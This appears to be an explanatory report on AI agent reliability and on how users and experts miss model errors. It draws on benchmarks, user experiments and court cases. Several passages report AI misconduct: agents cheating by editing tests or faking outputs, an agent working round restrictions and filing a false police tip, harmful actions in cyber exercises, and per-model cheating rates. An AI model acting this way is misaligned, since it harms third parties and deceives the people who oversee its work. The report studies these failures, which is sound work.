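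Agents' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had failed. Their average confidence has moved closer to their average success rate, but a supervisor can't use that to decide which results to check. When one success and one failure were picked at random from the most accurate agent's results, the success had the higher confidence only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5.5 did better on τ-bench, at 72%. But its score on the main predictability metric, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.837 it would have scored by stating 79.5% confidence in every answer.

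In *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say one reason they might be wrong is that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since people may tolerate a 1% error rate even if nobody can predict the errors. They reply that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that. They concede that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if reliability kept improving in a straight line. But they expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% is about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

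The dashboard has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models of late 2026, and its agents run on a single harness for each benchmark. The newest models it covers were more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable. It is unclear whether later models are more reliable.

### Performance on paid work

Newer models do have scores on tests built from real jobs. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's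 version and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Work that looks good can therefore fail because of a serious mistake. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* gives the example of an attractive window design that nobody would pay for because its dimensions are wrong.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch post for its newest models, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. At that rate, a client who commissioned all 240 projects would still have to reject about 140 of them.

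The July results also count against simple multiplication. Projects that took people longer were not generally harder for the agents, although longer tasks do tend to be harder in programming. The agents' developers had also added a way to repair faulty work. A separate critic agent opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety credited this arrangement with turning extra spending into better work. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for its rivals, so its lead wasn't entirely due to the model.

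A critic agent is not a substitute for a competent client, however. When the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with AI ones, the AI evaluators overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by about two and a half. Evaluators had to open the work in professional software and examine it as a paying customer would, which current agents do badly.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies a similar standard to software. It grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, would merge it. Code that runs correctly can still fail if, for example, it duplicates something the project already has or nobody else could maintain it. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

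In a less formal test, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of capabilities.

These figures are again averages. We can't tell from a 41.3% completion rate whether Fable 5.2 would complete the same projects a second time, or whether it could predict which ones it would complete. The second question matters more to a buyer. If the agent could reliably identify the projects it would fail, a buyer could give it all 240, keep the 41% it completed and give the rest to freelancers. Otherwise, someone has to judge its work on every project.

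### Failures that a success rate hides

An agent can also complete its task but do something unacceptable along the way. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read each full conversation and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page records violations in about 64% of tasks, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page records them in about 6%. Newer models are better at following rules, but at GPT-5.5's rate, an airline that handled a thousand requests a day would still have violations in about 64 of them.

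Some failures affect people who never asked for an agent's help. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and work inside the company. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to October coverage by *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, the police marked the tip as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

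This persistence is hard to separate from what makes agents useful. An agent that gives up at every obstacle will complete few tasks, and a benchmark that counts only completed tasks rewards agents that find a way round. A September 2026 report by Anthropic on earlier incidents, in which Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except in some cases where they tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the police tip did not come from a cyberattack exercise, which suggests that the broader habit of persisting is not limited to such exercises.

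Agents can raise their success rate by cheating, which means making a task look complete without doing the work, for instance by editing the tests that their code is supposed to pass. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model. An evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. The Princeton team found three ways its own agents could get access to GAIA's answers, including visiting websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, and blocked all three before publishing the final results.

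The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026, based on 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The 25 scenarios are not a sample of everyday work, so the rates may not carry over to an office. But the differences between models are too large to ignore, and the results for the two Google models show that the company behind a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Fable 5.2 leads on both tests of paid work but cheated about five times as often as Astra, which success rates alone would not reveal.

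Checking the finished product alone may not catch cheating or a forbidden shortcut, since the product can look fine. Someone also has to examine what the agent did, which is difficult when it works faster than a person can read. The alternative is to limit what the agent can do without permission. Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how independently it acts. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable running on its own.

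## Do ordinary users check what a model tells them?

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, it matters a lot whether the user notices. Most chatbot users are not experts in what they ask about, and several recent experiments have measured how often they accept wrong answers.

### Two acceptance rates

Experiments on whether users check a model's answers need to measure how often people accept an answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. With appropriate reliance, the first rate would be close to 100% and the second close to 0%. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance.

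Neither rate means much alone. Someone who accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones isn't telling them apart, and neither is someone who accepts half of each. Accepting fewer answers across the board makes a person more suspicious but no better at checking. Suppose a model is wrong a share e of the time, and a person accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

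e × b / (e × b + (1 − e) × a)

If 10% of a model's answers are wrong and a user accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, the same share as if nobody had checked. If the user still accepts 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, the share falls to 3.6%.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior researchers can observe. Asking people how much they trust a model is easier than observing whether they rely on it, but their answers can be misleading because people can't report errors they never noticed. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 90 people choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business,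 using either a conventional search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. In the last comparison, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, and only 47% of its users picked the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Yet at the end, both groups rated the reliability of their results equally high.

### Planting wrong answers in a reasoning test

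Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both rates in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They preregistered their predictions and analysis plans for all three. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question in the original test asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

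In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could open a chat with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each question, made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chat or reject its advice.

Users opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed the assistant 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. At these rates, if a model were wrong 10% of the time, 8.7% of the answers users accepted would be wrong, so their own judgment would lower the error rate only slightly.

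These percentages count only the questions on which people opened the chat. Across all the questions for which the assistant had a wrong answer ready, people followed it about 42% of the time (52.8% × 79.8%). Shaw and Nave found that, across all three experiments, when people opened the chat they followed the wrong answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time.

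People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident than the others.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a model's answer with little scrutiny. The acceptance rate probably overstates it, because the planted errors were answers that people tend to give anyway. Someone who would have written "10 cents" unaided counts as following the assistant, as would someone who thought hard, reached the same wrong answer and then saw the assistant agree. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the assistant misled people, because it compares them with others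 who had no assistant.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. The table shows how often participants followed the assistant once they had opened the chat.

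| Experiment and condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1: in the laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit lowered accuracy (from 46.9% to 32.6% without the assistant) but had no clear effect on how well people told good advice from bad. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may be why people appear to follow the assistant's correct answers less often under the limit. Frequent users of the chat got 71.3% of questions right under the limit when the assistant was accurate, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

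Payment and feedback worked much better. People rejected wrong answers more than twice as often and accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers, even though the feedback could have shown them that the assistant was often wrong. When the assistant was wrong, they got 45.5% of questions right, while people with the same payment and feedback got 64.2% right without the assistant. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, which matters because chatbot users rarely learn straight away that an answer was wrong.

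Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more easily misled, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less easily misled.

### When a search engine is one click away

Participants in these experiments were supposed to work without outside help. Someone who doubts a chatbot at home can easily check its answer with a search engine, which might solve the problem.

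Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people check a chatbot's answers in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on topics such as geography and biology, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. For example, one question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot answered Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

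Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Trust also made them more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so we can't tell from a high score on a trust questionnaire whether the trust is deserved.

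Some participants in the experiment also relied on the chatbot too little. Those who judged a question too hard for it rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, partly because Yazan and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which online sources conflict. Searching may still help with easier facts. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. But the same people were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted these tools more than usual, so the benefit may come from being the sort of person who consults several tools rather than from consulting them.

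About half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm manner. It opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance without people noticing. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance there. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy in either case. It may make people more agreeable in general.

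### Signs of overreliance in clicks and keystrokes

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so a company can't calculate the two rates by watching its users. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in how people work. They gave 77 people a version of GPT-4 that produced planted errors, and asked them to use it to rank survival equipment for the moon or a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers recorded every click, scroll, copy and paste, and scored overreliance by how far the errors affected the finished work. A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers compared the groups with the overreliance scores.

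| Behaviour | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Not found | Read through the task at the start |
| Going back to the model's answer | Before each decision | Once, before finishing alone |
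| Moving around the page | Quick scrolling to paste or copy a long block | Small changes to particular words |
| Hesitating | A long pause and a follow-up question, then acceptance | Not found |

The participants who hesitated apparently suspected a problem. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another disagreed with the model's ranking, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me". The experimenters had told the model to defend its errors, so asking it again was no check. A model without such instructions might have corrected itself, but users can't count on that.

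Liu and colleagues suggest that software could use these signs to decide when to interrupt someone with a warning. It would sometimes interrupt the wrong people, because someone with 15 minutes to finish a task may paste whole paragraphs to save time, or may paste them after reading them carefully. The hesitation pattern covered only nine participants, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't have enough data to predict overreliance from behaviour.

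### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Changing how a model answers may be easier than changing how people use it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people answers to difficult factual questions from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and they came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

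| What came with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.)

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, for which the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible. As a result, people who saw only the model's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Adding an explanation increased agreement in both cases, because participants wanted a reason to believe the answer and a fluent explanation gave them one whether or not the answer was true. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people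 tell the two apart.

The links had this effect even though most participants never opened one. Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no sources, while 45 opened at least one on every question that offered them, a split similar to the one between habitual checkers and non-checkers in the web-search experiment. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still got only 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including the wrong ones. The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, which is not true of every link that a chatbot provides.

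Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of these, from Theta, put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Some participants did the calculation and said so, but most accepted the answer anyway. This comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

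### Colouring the doubtful numbers

Marking exactly where an answer might be wrong produced the strongest improvement. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people another set of car comparisons and a tool based on GPT-3, an even older model. For some participants, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw the remaining measurements highlighted in green, and a control group saw plain text.

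On the comparison that the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of the control group chose the right car, compared with 53% of participants who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. The highlights helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who had asked for the whole comparison in one question, 2 of 19 in the control group asked a useful follow-up, compared with 15 of 31 who saw highlights. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high with or without highlights.

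However, the experimenters had set up favourable conditions for this. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the hard comparison, so its errors came with low probabilities. Asking again then produced the right numbers. But a model can also give a wrong answer a high probability, as the Sydney example showed, and the highlight would then be green. The usefulness of colour coding therefore depends on how well calibrated the model is on the particular task.

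### When not checking makes sense

All of these experiments used questions or tasks chosen to be difficult, and the researchers planted errors or made them more likely. The participants were students and other members of the public rather than professionals judging work in their own field, and they risked little more than a small payment. None of the experiments compared a model that is usually right with one that is often wrong, so we can't use their acceptance rates to predict what happens in daily use. People might check a bad answer from a familiar product more closely because they know the subject or will have to live with the result, or less closely because many previous answers were fine.

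Shaw and Nave acknowledge that accepting an answer without checking it is not always a mistake. Even in their first experiment, someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the 45.8% people scored alone. Copying looks far better when a model is right 95% of the time, and checking is then worthwhile mainly when an error would do real harm, as with the dose of a medicine.

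Sensible users would therefore check some answers but not others. In the web-search experiment, however, 145 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites either for all six questions or for none. The questions all had the same trivial stakes, so we can't tell whether the 63 who never visited one would have looked up a drug dose.

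## Do experts catch the errors?

Most people in those experiments had no special knowledge of the questions. Recent trials and court decisions show that physicians reading suggested diagnoses and lawyers reading draft briefs also miss many of a model's errors. They do so even though their knowledge of the subject and their professional duty to get it right ought to make them much better at catching such errors.

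### Physicians and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. Half of them had access to GPT-4o's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group scored the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

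| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because both groups had good recommendations for the other three cases. If the planted errors made no difference to those three, accuracy on the flawed cases was roughly 62%, about 29 points lower than with error-free recommendations. So the physicians probably still put the right diagnosis first in most of the flawed cases. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so some physicians never saw the errors.

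The trial had no unassisted group, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from bad recommendations making physicians do worse than they would have without ChatGPT. A physician who couldn't have solved a case alone would get it right with a good recommendation and still get it wrong with a bad one. The trial also had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped, but it clearly didn't make the physicians immune to bad recommendations.

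### A traffic light for doubtful diagnoses

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested cues meant to help physicians catch a model's errors. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a numeric rating for each recommendation with a red, orange or green light. The group that saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

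The trial's registration, which Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title, describes how the researchers planned to set the light's color. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. If that accuracy were 85%, for example, an average below 85% would turn the light red.

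| Ratings by the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 60% | 77% | Red |
| 95%, 90%, 88% | 91% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The two orange rows should worry a physician to different degrees. In one, the outputs of three models mildly agree, while in the other, one model's output expresses serious doubts that are not visible in the average.

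The three models may share a mistake, which is a bigger problem. GPT-5.1 is one of the raters, so it partly grades its own work, and the other two probably learned from much of the same text. The trial may not reveal this weakness, because the researchers chose the errors. GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to accept a diagnosis planted by someone else, but it may be confident in its own mistakes, as the model in the Sydney example was. The light would therefore probably work less well on errors that a model makes itself than it did in the trial.

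The physicians also saw both cues together, so the result doesn't show whether the reminder about accuracy would have had the same effect without the light.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Court decisions record errors that experts missed at work. The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. According to Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers with an injury claim against the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. They blamed a research subscription with limited access to federal cases. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made the lawyers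 write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

The database had grown to 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Many of them don't involve experts. The law firm DK Law counted about 1,400 earlier cases and attributed three in five to people representing themselves (*AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*). Pfefferkorn also found in October 2025 that such people accounted for most of the American cases (*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). If the three-in-five share still holds, lawyers are responsible for about 900 of the 2,334 cases.

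We can't calculate an error rate from either total. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the problem and a court then finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. The database therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. We also don't know how many filings people prepared with AI. For example, two error rates that differ by a factor of 125 could both lead courts to record 400 cases in a quarter. This could happen if people filed a million AI-assisted documents, 0.08% contained invented material and courts caught half of those. It could also happen if people filed 40,000, 10% contained invented material and courts caught a tenth of those.

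Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and reports that Charlotin mostly credits better models for the decline. That may be right, but cases can take months to reach the database, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow. Subtracting the last three figures from the November total leaves 1,406 cases up to the end of March, but on April 3, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put Charlotin's total at just over 1,200. Up to 200 of those 1,406 cases were therefore added later.

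Scientific references are easier to audit, because researchers can check all of them and not just those that caused a dispute. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The papers' own authors missed these errors too, presumably because they hadn't looked up the sources.

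### A correction that removed the quotation marks

A 2026 Delaware case shows how a false statement of law can get past people who know the risks. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over advance payment of legal fees, the plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22 that their lawyer had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, describes what followed in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026).

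The lawyer who signed the brief admitted the next day that he had not verified the citations, blamed a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real 2002 decision, for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. The decision concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. The lawyer also complained that his opponents should have told him about the problem before telling the court. Will replied that false citations leave "nothing to negotiate or compromise".

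Under the court's Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments. Will accepted that lawyers may use AI to prepare filings, but held that they can't delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to a program. On July 1 she ordered the lawyer and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why she should not sanction them. The lawyer had to say who entered the prompts, how the citations were checked, and whether he had read the decisions before correcting the brief.

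The answers make it hard to blame the errors on ignorance. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and ran its trial of the tool. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without reading the cited decisions or rechecking the citations himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its training. In November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm because of those precautions. Brinsa reports that she saw no point in ordering more classes on AI ethics, since he had already taken several and helped lead the firm's own training.

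### How researchers check

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers check a language model's output as they worked, whereas the Delaware lawyer had to reconstruct his checking afterwards. The researchers, eleven PhD students and five postdocs, were asked to think aloud while spending half an hour on a task they already planned to do with a language model, such as finding papers or summarising one. They knew how to do research, but most had studied their topic for two years or less. Most used GPT-4o.

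Nine of them said outright that they didn't trust language models, but they still didn't check everything. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or another piece of work, which is sensible if they remember to do it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues worry that the check may never happen, and that a false claim can keep influencing someone who once believed it.

Researchers usually checked the model's output when it clashed with something they already knew. People summarising a familiar paper noticed misattributed claims and went back to the source, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers, where they were less likely to notice an error. A check that seemed to confirm the output could also make people less careful. One participant looked up a quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, declared it correct and didn't check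 the next two quotations.

Some checks failed even though the researcher made an effort:

- One participant asked ChatGPT for sources three times and got invented references in a convincing academic format.
- Others searched a paper for a phrase from the model's summary and found nothing, because the model had reworded the passage.
- A participant who distrusted the chatbot trusted a label on the linked search tool, which wrongly called a paper a systematic review, and discarded the paper for that reason.

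Models also tended to repeat the wording of the request in their opening paragraph and list papers with suitable titles. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this the "illusion of relevance". Participants often had to open a paper to discover that it didn't support the claim, and some first reread their own prompts to check whether they had made a mistake.

The study doesn't give an error rate either, because nobody counted how many false statements the 16 researchers missed. Its think-aloud method also reveals little about quick decisions not to check a statement.

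### Three reasons for a missed error

An expert who accepts a wrong answer may not have checked it, may have checked it and been unable to tell it was wrong, or may have been anchored, meaning the model's answer pulled the expert's own judgment towards it. The physicians' scores don't show which of these happened. To distinguish them, researchers would need to record what each physician opened and read, and have similar physicians diagnose the same cases without the model.

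The best explanation for the Delaware brief is that no one checked *Perconti*, because anyone who could read a court opinion could have found that the case was about something else. This also happens with specialised products. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool by Westlaw, a major legal research service, without confirming them.

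Legal authorities mostly respond with duties and penalties. The State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that a signature should also certify quotations and holdings. A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in March 2026. Penalties may make lawyers more careful, but the Delaware lawyer already knew about the duty to check. Making the check hard to skip would probably help more, for example by having the signing lawyer open each cited passage next to the sentence that relies on it.

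Software can do part of this work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. An agent built on the older GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was 55.0%. If both figures describe the same flags, roughly 59% of its flags were false alarms that a lawyer would have to look up. All five models did poorly on subtle errors, and they couldn't read cases behind a paywall.

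Several of the academic researchers seem to have checked the output but been unable to tell whether it was right. One asked for sources three times, and more diligence wouldn't have helped. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to confirm independently. The remedy is therefore to make output easier to confirm, or to send it to someone who knows that particular subject. When one researcher uploaded a paper, the model gave the page number of a quotation, which made the quotation easy to check.

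Some forms of explanation can help experts too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases and saw a model's diagnoses with different kinds of explanation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. A list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Lay users, by contrast, agreed more with both right and wrong answers when Theta explained them. The reasoning may have been more useful to radiologists because they can compare each step with the scan.

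Anchoring can affect experts even when they examine the evidence themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

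| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference unless the suggestion was wrong. Then it made a large difference, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of those mammograms. As in the physicians' trial, part of each drop may come from losing a helpful hint. Some radiologists may also have stopped looking closely after ten correct suggestions in a row, so the drops don't measure anchoring alone.

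More training in how models work is unlikely to be enough, given how the physicians did after 20 hours of it. A more direct remedy would be for the expert to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so that any disagreement is visible and needs an explanation. But the expert would then do the whole job unaided first, losing most of the time the model could have saved. That loss is easier to justify for a mammogram than for a routine letter.

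## When does expert checking improve the result, and when does it make it worse?

Experts who check a model's work can miss its errors or change right answers to wrong ones. Trials with planted errors, such as those with physicians in Pakistan, mostly show the harm from missed errors. A company deciding whether to pay for checking needs to estimate the size of both problems.

### What one review is worth

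Let p be the share of a model's items that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Let f be the share of correct items that the reviewer spoils, M the loss from spoiling one, and c the cost of the review. On average, reviewing one item is worth

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − c

The first term is the loss the review prevents, and the second is the damage it does. The earlier estimate of when a $20 check pays for itself left out the second term.

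Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong items and spoils 2% of the correct ones, each wrong item that remains costs $1,000, and each review costs $5 (these figures are made up). If 5% of the items are wrong to begin with, a review on average prevents $25 of losses, causes $19 and costs $5, for a net gain of $1. If only 1% are wrong, it prevents $5, causes $19.80 and costs $5, for a net loss of $19.80.

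| Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Value if a missed error costs $1,000 | Value if a missed error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | −$19.80 | $225.20 |
| 5% | 4.4% | $1.00 | $1,226 |
| 10% | 6.8% | $27.00 | $2,477 |
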